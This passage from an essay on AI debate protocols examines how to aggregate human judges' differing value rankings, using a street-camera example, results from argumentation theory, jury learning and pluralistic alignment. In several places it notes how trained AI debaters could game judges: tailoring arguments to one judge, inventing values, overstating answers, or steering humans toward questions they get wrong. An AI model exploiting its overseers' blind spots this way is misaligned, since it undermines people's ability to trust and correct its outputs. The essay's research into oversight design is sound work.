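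If the judges are lined up in the order Omar, Ana, Lena, then on every pair of values, the judges who agree are next to each other. Ana is in the middle, so she is always in the majority, and the panel ends up with her ranking. The conflict arises because she is the only judge who says no to the cameras.

Voting on the verdict seems better if the city only has to decide about these cameras, since two of the three judges want them after hearing the debate. But the panel then has no shared reason for its decision. Omar supports the cameras because safety outranks privacy, while Lena supports them because deleting the footage answers the privacy objection. If the city needs a policy it can apply to later cases, there is some reason to have the panel vote on the ranking instead. But judges could manipulate that vote. Omar could save the cameras by pretending to hold S ≻ P ≻ E, which would change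 the panel's ranking to P ≻ S ≻ E.

Such conflicts needn't be common. If all six rankings are equally frequent and three judges are drawn at random, there are 216 possible panels. In 18 of them (8%), the majority approves the cameras but the panel's ranking implies rejecting them. In another 12 (6%), the panel has no ranking.

### Rankings that form a cycle

Suppose Omar now puts safety above economy and so holds S ≻ E ≻ P. This doesn't affect Omar's view of the cameras, since no argument about safety attacks one about economy or vice versa. But it does affect the panel:

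- Ana and Omar rank economy above privacy.
- Ana and Lena rank privacy above safety.
- Omar and Lena rank safety above economy.

Each judge has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The same thing happened in the earlier case of cameras, street lights and patrols, where the judges ranked options instead of values.

The panel could avoid the contradiction by voting on two of the pairs and inferring the third. The verdict would then depend on which two pairs it votes on, so whoever sets the agenda could choose the outcome without changing anyone's vote. If the panel votes on economy against privacy and privacy against safety, it gets E ≻ P ≻ S and rejects the cameras. Either of the other two combinations gives P ≻ S ≻ E or S ≻ E ≻ P, and the panel installs them.

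The problem can return across several debates even if the judges vote only on verdicts. If three debates each require a choice between a different pair of values, this panel will favour economy over privacy, privacy over safety, and safety over economy. A model trained on those verdicts would learn from a set of priorities that no judge holds.

Cycles can't occur if the judges can be lined up so that, for any two values, the judges who rank one above the other are all on one side. Ana, Omar and Lena could be lined up this way before Omar's change. Cycles may therefore be rare where one broad disagreement, such as how much to trust the government, explains most of the differences between the judges' rankings.

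### Combining rankings or combining defeats

Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019), in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, studied two ways for a group to form a common view of a dispute. The group can combine its members' value rankings and work out which attacks succeed under the combined ranking, or it can combine their *defeat graphs*, which show the attacks that succeed for each member. The second method doesn't require members to reveal their values, and they may find it easier to say whether an objection works than to rank abstract values.

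But a combined defeat graph may not correspond to any ranking. Suppose a safety argument attacks a privacy argument, which attacks an economy argument, which attacks the safety argument. For Ana, Lena and Omar (after the change), exactly one of these attacks succeeds, and it is a different one for each judge. If the panel decides each attack by majority vote, all three attacks fail by two votes to one, and the panel accepts all three arguments. No ranking allows this, because it would have to place privacy above safety, economy above privacy, and safety above economy.

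Lisowski and colleagues prove that changing the threshold doesn't help. For any rule that keeps an attack when a fixed share of the group accepts it, some group will produce a graph that no ranking explains. They then extend the result using Arrow's impossibility theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists Kenneth Arrow's four conditions for combining people's preferences: the method must handle any preferences, respect unanimous ones, give no one the power to decide everything, and compare two options using only people's views of those two. With three or more options, no method meets all four. Similarly, if a rule for combining defeat graphs respects unanimity, decides each attack separately and always gives a graph that some ranking explains, it must copy one member's graph.

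Combining rankings always gives a result that a ranking explains, but the result may depend on preferences that have nothing to do with the dispute. The paper's example is a debate about banning diesel cars. The values are economic viability (V), fairness (F), the environment (N) and infrastructure (I), and three experts rank them as follows:

- Expert 1: V ≻ I ≻ F ≻ N
- Expert 2: V ≻ N ≻ F ≻ I
- Expert 3: F ≻ N ≻ V ≻ I

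Under the Borda rule, each value gets a point from an expert for every value ranked below it. The totals are 7 for economic viability, 5 for fairness, 4 for the environment and 2 for infrastructure. Fairness therefore ranks above the environment, and the objection that artisans can't afford new vehicles defeats the ban. (Experts 2 and 3 would both accept the ban individually, so this is also a case of the discursive dilemma.)

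If Expert 2 swaps the two lowest values, fairness and infrastructure, the same attacks succeed for Expert 2 as before, but fairness loses a point and ties with the environment. If the tie-break favours the environment, the ban stands, so the swap has changed the decision even though it did not affect how Expert 2 saw the debate.

Any method that avoids this problem in general and respects unanimity must again follow a single member. There are two exceptions. The first is when there are only two values, such as safety and privacy. The second is when every pair of values is opposed in at least one attack, because each defeat graph then shows the whole ranking. The street camera example does not meet the second condition, since no attack sets safety against economy.

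Lisowski and colleagues propose a compromise in which members submit defeat graphs, a fixed convention assigns a ranking to each graph, and the group combines those rankings. The result always fits some ranking, and members don't have to state theirs. But in a case like the diesel ban, the convention for choosing between Expert 2's two possible rankings would decide the outcome, which seems arbitrary. The method also assumes that everyone agrees on the arguments and their values, but Bodanza and Freidin's students often disagreed about them.

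### Losing a unanimous verdict

A stranger failure is possible when there are more arguments. Add two to the street camera debate:

- **e** (E), which attacks d: A national grant would pay for the deletion system.
- **f** (independence, I), which attacks e: The grant would give the national government a say in how the city uses the cameras.

Three new judges all approve the cameras, for different reasons:

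| Ranking | Why the case for cameras stands |
|---|---|
| E ≻ I ≻ P ≻ S | The grant answers the objection about cost. |
| I ≻ P ≻ E ≻ S | The cost is no reason to give up deletion, which protects privacy. |
| I ≻ E ≻ S ≻ P | Safety matters more than privacy. |

Majority votes on each pair of values give the ranking I ≻ E ≻ P ≻ S, with no cycle. Under this ranking, the city refuses the grant, can't afford deletion and rejects the cameras because they threaten privacy. Combining the judges' rankings this way reverses their three-to-nil vote for the cameras. Voting on each attack gives the same result.

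*Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2017) considers rules that keep every attack that all members accept, exclude any that none accept, treat all attacks alike and decide each one separately. With four or more arguments, the only such rule that always preserves an argument everyone accepts is a dictatorship. With three or fewer, keeping every attack that at least one member accepts also does this.

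A group could instead vote on whether to accept each argument, as *Pareto Optimality and Strategy Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation (Extended Version)* (2016) discusses. This would keep the unanimous verdict for the cameras, but it fails in the three-argument circle, where each argument has two supporters and the panel accepts all of them. *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (2014) proves that no method of combining people's evaluations meets all of a short list of minimal conditions, and considers relaxing the requirement that the group's position be coherent. An incoherent position may be acceptable for training debaters, which needs only a winner for each debate, but it would be harder to accept from a panel that has to explain its decisions.

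### Unanimity and supermajorities

A panel could require more than a bare majority. If it has one judge for each of the six rankings and approves cameras only when all six agree, approval means the conclusion holds under every ranking, even if the judges have different reasons. This protects people like Ana, whom a majority vote would overrule. But with four values, such a panel would need 24 judges.

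Unanimity also blocks proposals that nearly everyone wants. If 90% of people approve of something, a random panel of twelve will approve it unanimously only 28% of the time. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the status quo, since one judge like Ana can keep cameras out of a city that has none, and one judge like Omar can keep them in a city that already has them.

There are sometimes good reasons to favour one side, as with the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial. Irving and Askell suggest that when an AI system finds that the answer to a question depends on a disagreement between people, it could look for an action that is reasonable either way, or return the question to people for more deliberation. Their suggestion makes sense when acting could be catastrophic and waiting would do little harm. It's less convincing if people are being assaulted while the panel deliberates.

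A stricter rule also changes what debaters learn. Under majority rule, Alice needs to persuade two of the three judges to win approval. If approval must be unanimous, Bob can block it by persuading just one. If he knows who is on the panel, he can write everything for one judge, Ana, and ignore the other two.

A panel ranking k values can prevent cycles by requiring a supermajority of more than (k − 1)/k of the judges for each comparison, which means more than two thirds for three values and more than four fifths for five. With three values, a cycle would need three groups of judges, each larger than two thirds of the panel. Groups that large must have at least one judge in common, and that judge's own ranking would have to be circular, which is impossible. However, the panel may then fail to rank anything. Ana, Omar and Lena decided every comparison by exactly two thirds, so under this rule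 they would have no collective ranking.

Developers already face these choices in systems where several AI models discuss a question and give a joint answer. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) reports that 46.4% of the systems it covers choose an answer by majority vote and 20.6% by consensus. In one system, Auto-Arena, a committee of judges decides by majority vote. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compares thresholds of 50%, 66% and 100%, and several kinds of ballot. In approval voting, each model lists the answers it finds acceptable, and in cumulative voting it divides up to 25 points among them.

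The choice of rule matters even more when the voters have different values. Suppose five judges divide over the three footage policies as the population did earlier, with three ranking "keep" first, two ranking it last, and all five placing "delete" in their top two. If each judge has one vote, "keep" wins with three votes, but under a 66% threshold there is no decision. If each judge approves their top two policies, "delete" wins with five approvals. Cumulative voting would let the two judges who rank "keep" last show how strongly they oppose it, but it would also reward them for exaggerating.

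### Choosing who sits on the panel

The choice of judges can matter as much as the rule. Irving and Askell wanted to find people who are unusually good at judging debates, and one test they mention is comparing a person's verdicts with those of other judges. This test is reasonable for questions of fact, but on the street camera question it would screen out the 30% who disagree with the majority. The remaining judges would look very reliable because they all agreed. Irving and Askell warned that any such filter could introduce bias.

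Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, make the composition of the panel an explicit choice. They worked on classifiers that detect toxic comments online, a task on which people often disagree. Developers usually train these classifiers on the majority's label, so whoever happened to label the data determines whose view prevails. Jury learning works differently:

1. A model learns to predict how each individual annotator would rate a new comment.
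2. The developer decides who should fill the twelve seats of a jury, for example six women and six men.
3. The system fills the seats at random with annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them.
4. It repeats this for 100 juries and uses the median result.

Gordon and colleagues used a dataset of 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. They asked online moderators to design juries, and the 16 juries they analysed had 2.9 times the share of non-White members found in the original data. On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions. Annotators disagreed more about the comments whose labels changed (46.4% of the time, against 37.2% for the rest), so the reversals were mostly not random. But the standard classifier was worse than the jury model at predicting individual ratings, so some of the reversals may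 be due to the better model and not to the choice of jurors.

Another of their results is a reason not to choose debate judges by demographic group. On a scale from 0 to 4, the standard classifier's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 on average. A version of their model that used only people's groups was off by 0.81, and the full model, which also learned about individuals, was off by 0.61, so most of the improvement came from the information about individuals. If a panel is supposed to represent different rankings of values, it would be safer to measure the rankings than to guess them from age, race or politics.

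Two features of jury learning would carry over well to debate. The composition of a jury can depend on the question, so a debate about street cameras could reserve seats for people who live on the affected streets. The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse its decision. If eight of twelve judges approve the cameras, a majority against would require replacing three of them with opponents. Recording that number with the verdict would let developers distinguish a narrow decision from a lopsided one.

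Predicted jurors are a weaker substitute for real ones in a debate than in rating comments for toxicity. A comment is short and resembles others the annotator has rated, whereas a judge in a debate may be persuaded by an argument they have never heard. Jury learning also leaves out discussion between jurors, and Gordon and colleagues tested it only on toxicity ratings.

The method also leaves open who should choose the jury. Most of the moderators aimed for diversity or equal representation, but a developer could just as easily leave out a group that tends to vote against what the developer wants. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing who is on each jury and letting people affected by its decisions test alternatives and object, much as lawyers in US courts can challenge the removal of jurors on improper grounds. They also worry that companies will blame the jury for decisions the companies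 should answer for.

Publishing a panel's composition puts the judges' privacy at risk. To show that a panel represents people who put privacy first, developers have to collect and store information about its members' values, and someone could use that information to identify them. Debaters could also use a published list of the panel's rankings to learn exactly whom they have to persuade.

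## Separating value disputes from factual ones in the protocol

When a panel splits over the street cameras, the votes don't show whether the judges rank values differently, have a fact wrong, or understood an argument in a way the debaters didn't intend. Developers need to know the cause before they combine the verdicts.

### Can rankings explain the disagreement?

Airiau, Bonzon and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalisation of Profiles of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, develop a test for whether different value rankings alone could explain a group's disagreement. Each person says which arguments defeat which others. The group's answers are *rationalisable* if one shared set of attacks between arguments, one shared assignment of values to those arguments, and a value ranking for each person would together produce exactly those answers.

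Ruth and Daniel's answers about the kitchen camera are rationalisable, because their opposite rankings of safety and privacy explain why each accepts only one of the two attacks. Suppose their brother Tom says that neither the argument about falls nor the one about filming defeats the other. No ranking explains his answer, because he would have to rank safety above privacy and also privacy above safety to reject both attacks. If he ranked them equally, both attacks would succeed.

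Tom's case has the same form as an example from Airiau and colleagues, who suggest asking someone in this position whether they really see no conflict between the arguments. Tom might reply that the camera can stay off until a sensor detects a fall. That is a claim about how the camera works, which the debaters can check.

If everyone agrees on the value labels, the general test has four steps:

1. Combine every defeat that anyone reports into one graph of attacks. Adding attacks that nobody reports would only make the answers harder to explain.
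2. For each judge, list the attacks in the graph that the judge rejects. Each rejection requires the judge to rank the target's value above the attacker's.
3. Check that these requirements don't contradict one another, as they would if the judge rejected all three attacks in a circle of three arguments.
4. Check that the requirements don't also cancel an attack that the judge accepts.

A computer can do this quickly, one judge at a time. In the street camera example, each judge would say whether each of the four attacks succeeds. A judge with a strict ranking must accept the attack of c (the city deletes the footage) on b (cameras record everyone), since both are about privacy. The judge must also accept exactly one of the two attacks between a and b, and may accept or reject d's attack on c. So only 4 of the 16 possible sets of answers fit a ranking. A judge who says that deletion doesn't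 answer the privacy objection, perhaps because they doubt that the city will delete the footage, will fail the test.

Votes alone would not be enough for this test, because "install" and "don't install" each fit at least one ranking. Even a list of the arguments someone accepts can have many explanations. Airiau and colleagues describe a study by Tremblay and Abi-Zeid that drew 20 arguments and seven values from debates about a project in Québec. A committee had accepted five of the arguments, and even after narrowing the candidates, the researchers had 18 graphs that might explain this.

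The test is also weaker if researchers can choose the labels after seeing the answers. They could give every argument its own value, and ranking the values would then be the same as ranking the arguments. Limiting the number of values prevents this but can make the test much harder to compute. The problem is NP-complete if the limit is three or more and people consider different sets of arguments. There is a fast method for two values when everyone considers the same arguments, and judges who read the same transcript should come close to doing so.

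Judges need to answer factual questions as well, because passing the test doesn't prove that a dispute is about values. If Daniel wrongly believes that the camera sends its pictures to the manufacturer, he may give the same answers as someone who has the facts right and puts privacy first. Developers can use a failed test to decide where to ask a follow-up question, but they can't assume that someone has a fact wrong, since people may disagree about the labels or interpret an argument differently.

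### Treating disagreement as judge error

The safety case of Buhl and colleagues assumes that human input, real or simulated, rewards correct answers reliably enough on the questions that judges face. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want future protocols to reduce the effect of systematic human errors, and cite work that Irving published in 2025. Irving's protocol assumes that judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. It works as follows:

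1. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false.
2. Bob chooses a rule that marks certain questions as ones the judges get wrong.
3. The developers check on a sample of questions that the rule marks no more than a fraction ε.
4. The debate goes ahead. Whenever it needs a human answer to a marked question, Bob can replace that answer with whatever he likes.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any fraction ε of the questions. Bob's rule might be far too long to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob near the start and asking it whether to mark each question. Resetting the copy before each question stops it from adapting its answers as the debate goes on.

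Even for factual questions, judges' error rate depends on which questions developers count. Judges may be wrong about only 1% of the questions people normally ask, while trained debaters lead them to strange questions that they nearly always get wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar concern about research by AI agents, where optimisation pressure concentrates mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

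A common difference in values breaks the assumption more directly. Suppose that a fifth of all questions depend on whether privacy outranks safety. Whichever judge's answers the developers treat as correct, Ruth's or Daniel's, the other judge is wrong about a fifth of all questions. With ε at 1%, the guarantee doesn't apply to that other judge. With ε at 20%, Bob can overwrite every answer that depends on the comparison, so Alice can't win any argument that needs it. He could also use his allowance to overwrite answers about facts, which would defeat some sound arguments. In a debate about cameras, far more than a fifth of the questions may be about privacy and safety.

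Asking again, or asking more people, doesn't solve this problem. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show that one AI system can prove its answer to a human without an opponent if the answer would stay the same after changes to a small fraction of the human judgements behind it. The human only has to spot-check some of those judgements. To make tasks this robust, Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Rephrasing catches careless mistakes, but Daniel will put privacy first however the question is worded, and a majority vote adopts the more common ranking. The street camera verdict also depends on only two comparisons of values, so changing one answer can reverse it.

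Irving's protocol is designed for errors whose location is unknown. When judges rank values differently, developers often know which questions the judges will disagree on, so the protocol can handle those questions separately.

### Arguing that two options can't be compared

Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. In the vacation example, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare with confidence. To rebut her, Bob has to name an advantage of Bali that Alice can't answer with an advantage of Alaska that the judge can't compare with it. If he mentions Bali's warm beaches, Alice can mention Alaska's glaciers, and she wins if the judge doesn't know how to weigh the two.

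They also describe a case in which a debater can demonstrate that ignorance is justified. The debaters are arguing about who would win a long game, and Alice says it would take more than the 100 moves the debate allows to find out. They then play 100 moves, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If she is still in the game at the end, her claim was right.

The test from Airiau and colleagues can sometimes detect that a person finds values incomparable. Suppose x attacks both y and z, and y attacks z. Someone rejects only x's attack on z, so they must rank z's value above x's. Wherever they put y's value in the ranking, at least one of the attacks they accept would fail. Their answers are consistent only if they can't compare y's value with the other two.

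This helps when a single judge is torn, but Ruth and Daniel aren't. Both can compare safety with privacy, so both would reject Alice's claim that the options are incomparable, and they would still disagree about the camera.

### Naming a ranking under which the answer fails

A second protocol tests directly whether an answer depends on the ranking. It is derived here from the theory of objective acceptance and has not been the subject of any experiment. Like Irving's protocol, it lets Bob replace some of the judge's answers, but only those about which value ranks higher, and he has to do so consistently:

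1. The debaters settle the factual claims first, and the judge decides any that remain in dispute. They then agree on a list of arguments, with their attacks and values.
2. Alice gives an answer and says under which rankings it holds.
3. Bob names a ranking for which he thinks she is wrong.
4. The judge deletes the attacks that fail under Bob's ranking and works out which arguments stand. If the result contradicts what Alice said, Bob wins. Otherwise, Alice wins.

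The answer holds under a ranking if at least one argument for it stands.

If Alice says that the city should install the cameras under every ranking, Bob names E ≻ P ≻ S and wins. If she says that the city should install them only when safety ranks above privacy, Bob names P ≻ S ≻ E, under which the cameras are acceptable because the city deletes the footage. The answer he can't refute is "Install the cameras, unless economy ranks above privacy and privacy above safety." For each ranking, the verdict is:

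| Ranking | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| S ≻ P ≻ E | Install | Preventing crime matters more than the privacy objection. |
| S ≻ E ≻ P | Install | Preventing crime matters more than the privacy objection. |
| P ≻ S ≻ E | Install | Deletion answers the privacy objection and is worth its cost. |
| P ≻ E ≻ S | Install | Deletion answers the privacy objection and is worth its cost. |
| E ≻ S ≻ P | Install | Deletion costs too much, but safety outranks privacy anyway. |
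| E ≻ P ≻ S | Don't install | Deletion costs too much, and privacy outranks safety. |

A resident can reach their own verdict by answering at most two questions. If they rank safety above privacy, the answer is to install the cameras. If they don't, the answer depends on whether they rank economy above privacy.

In this protocol, the judge's own values have no effect on who wins. Ruth and Daniel would both apply the ranking Bob named and should get the same result, so a debater gains nothing by guessing which of them is judging. Judges may find it hard to set their own priorities aside, but once everyone has agreed on the arguments, attacks and labels, a computer can apply the ranking instead.

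Li and colleagues argue that theorists will have to stop treating human judgement purely as a black box to extend debate to more problems, though they doubt that anyone could read it like computer code. A stated ranking of values makes one small part of human judgement readable, while judgements about facts remain a black box.

Bob's ranking is quick to check, but finding it may be very hard when there are many values. If only one ranking refutes Alice, a random guess finds it one time in six with three values and one time in 120 with five. Li and colleagues' own protocol would not allow her claim, because it limits how sensitive a claim can be. A claim that something holds in all of n cases has a sensitivity of n, because one exception overturns it, so a claim about all six rankings would break a limit of, say, 4. The protocol has this limit because it doesn't assume that Bob can tell which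 of Alice's subclaims is false. Asking him to name a ranking does assume this, so it suits disputes with few enough values for him to try every ranking.

### When "it depends on your values" is an excuse

A debater who is about to lose may say that the answer depends on the judge's values. Irving and colleagues saw the general danger that debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. They thought developers could only partly measure this. Developers would notice debaters who always admitted ignorance, but might not notice when one debater should have admitted it and the other could not win by pointing this out.

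When Bob can name a ranking, Alice can't safely answer "it depends", because she has to say what it depends on. Suppose the deletion system is free, which makes the cameras acceptable under every ranking. If Alice says that people who put privacy first should reject them, Bob names P ≻ S ≻ E and wins. In Kenton et al., critics stopped conceding because conceding lost them the reward. This protocol removes that reason to overstate an answer, because an accurate conditional answer wins.

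It's harder to stop debaters from inventing values. Suppose Bob adds the argument that cameras would spoil the look of the old town, and labels it "heritage". Unless Alice has a reply that also appeals to heritage, the case for cameras fails under any ranking that puts heritage first. If debaters can add values freely, almost every proposal will fail under some ranking, and the protocol will classify almost every dispute as a dispute about values.

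Developers could restrict Bob to rankings that real people hold, and publish how common each one is. If a survey finds nobody who puts heritage first, Bob can't use that ranking. This seems reasonable for most practical decisions, although a survey can miss small groups, and people might adopt a new ranking after hearing a good argument for it.

### Disagreement about the labels

The protocol assumes that everyone agrees which value each argument promotes, but Bodanza and Freidin's students often disagreed with the theorist about this. Changing one label can greatly affect the outcome. Someone who worries about stalkers getting hold of the recordings might classify b, the argument that cameras record everyone's movements, under safety. Then a and b have the same value and defeat each other under every ranking. Only c can break the deadlock by defeating b, which it does under P ≻ S ≻ E and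 P ≻ E ≻ S. The other four rankings, including both that put safety first, give no verdict.

One remedy is to ask several people to label the arguments independently before the debate, and let Bob use any label that a fair number of them chose. Alice would then have to give an answer that holds under each of these labels or add the label as a further condition. This would make unconditional answers rarer, but an unconditional answer that depends on a disputed label is less well supported than it appears.

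The test from Airiau and colleagues can help locate the disagreement. If no set of rankings explains the judges' answers under the agreed labels, but one does when b is relabeled as a safety argument, then the judges probably took b to be about safety. Neither remedy stops Bob from restating his objection about price as an objection about leaks.

### Waiting while people disagree

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell call an AI system aligned if it recognises what it doesn't know and chooses actions that turn out well however the uncertainty is resolved. They accept that this isn't always possible, as when a driver whose brakes have failed must quickly choose which way to swerve. But they believe that for long-term safety, doing nothing is usually a safe fallback, since it leaves people where they would be without powerful AI. Before a decision that might be catastrophic,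 people can delay and gather more data.

Doing nothing favours some values over others, and so does requiring a unanimous panel. While Ruth and Daniel argue, the kitchen has no camera, which is what Daniel wanted, and their mother may fall.

Irving and Askell wrote that inaction is hopefully safe but may not be optimal. The case for waiting depends on whether the verdict could change, as well as on the drawbacks of delay. The street camera verdict depends on the ranking only because the deletion system costs too much. If a cheaper system will be available next year, a delay could produce a verdict that holds under all six rankings. If nothing relevant is likely to change, a delay only helps the people who prefer things as they are. The debaters could therefore treat "wait a year" as a possible answer, so that Bob can name a ranking under which waiting is wrong.

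Buhl and colleagues rely on a similar fallback. The protocol they describe returns no answer when an argument is too sensitive to small errors. This avoids false outputs, but they acknowledge that the protocol isn't very useful if it returns no answer to a large share of questions. For an AI research assistant, a missing answer may only cause a delay, but a city that gets no answer about cameras still has to decide whether to install them.

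### Pluralistic alignment and the Habermas Machine

Research on *pluralistic alignment* asks how a model should respond when people's values differ, usually without any debate. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) credits Sorensen and colleagues (2024) with distinguishing three kinds:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents the range of reasonable answers.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model faithfully adopts a perspective that someone specifies.
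- **Distributional pluralism:** the model reflects how common different values are in a population.

A conditional verdict sets out the defensible answers about the cameras and gives the answer for any ranking a user specifies. It doesn't show how many people hold each ranking, which would require a survey.

In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) reviewed 70 works available by October 2026. Only 29 stated both a pluralistic aim and whose judgements would determine success. Some of these had several aims or populations, giving 38 combinations, of which 18 were distributional, 16 steerable and only 4 Overton. So relatively little work has pursued the Overton aim of presenting the range of answers that people would defend. One recent example is *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which trains a single small model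 to give several perspectives. An earlier system used separate models for different communities and another model to merge their answers.

Wu and Bodhwani also show why matching the overall split of opinion isn't enough. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other support a policy. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still correctly predicts 50% support overall. Looking only at answers can also hide a model's priorities. In one domain, *Whose Alignment?* found that models had similar accuracy but differed greatly in how well their decision process matched an organisation's policy. In the street camera example, a model could give the right verdict for five rankings, and nobody would know which one it would apply to the next decision.

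Debate could give pluralistic alignment an opponent who checks whether a verdict follows from the values behind it. Research on pluralistic alignment could supply evidence of what people value. Wu and Bodhwani count a viewpoint towards Overton pluralism only if people support it or have validated it, and nearly the same rule would keep Bob from inventing values.

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, is designed to find common ground instead. People write down their opinions on an issue, and a language model drafts statements that the group might endorse. The participants rank and criticise the drafts, and the model revises its statement. Participants tended to prefer the model's statements to those of human mediators. A process like this might help Ruth and Daniel find an option that neither had considered, such as a sensor that detects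 falls without filming. But people can endorse a statement that leaves the decision open, for example that the city should take both safety and privacy seriously. A conditional verdict gives a definite answer for each ranking, though someone still has to decide which ranking the city should follow.
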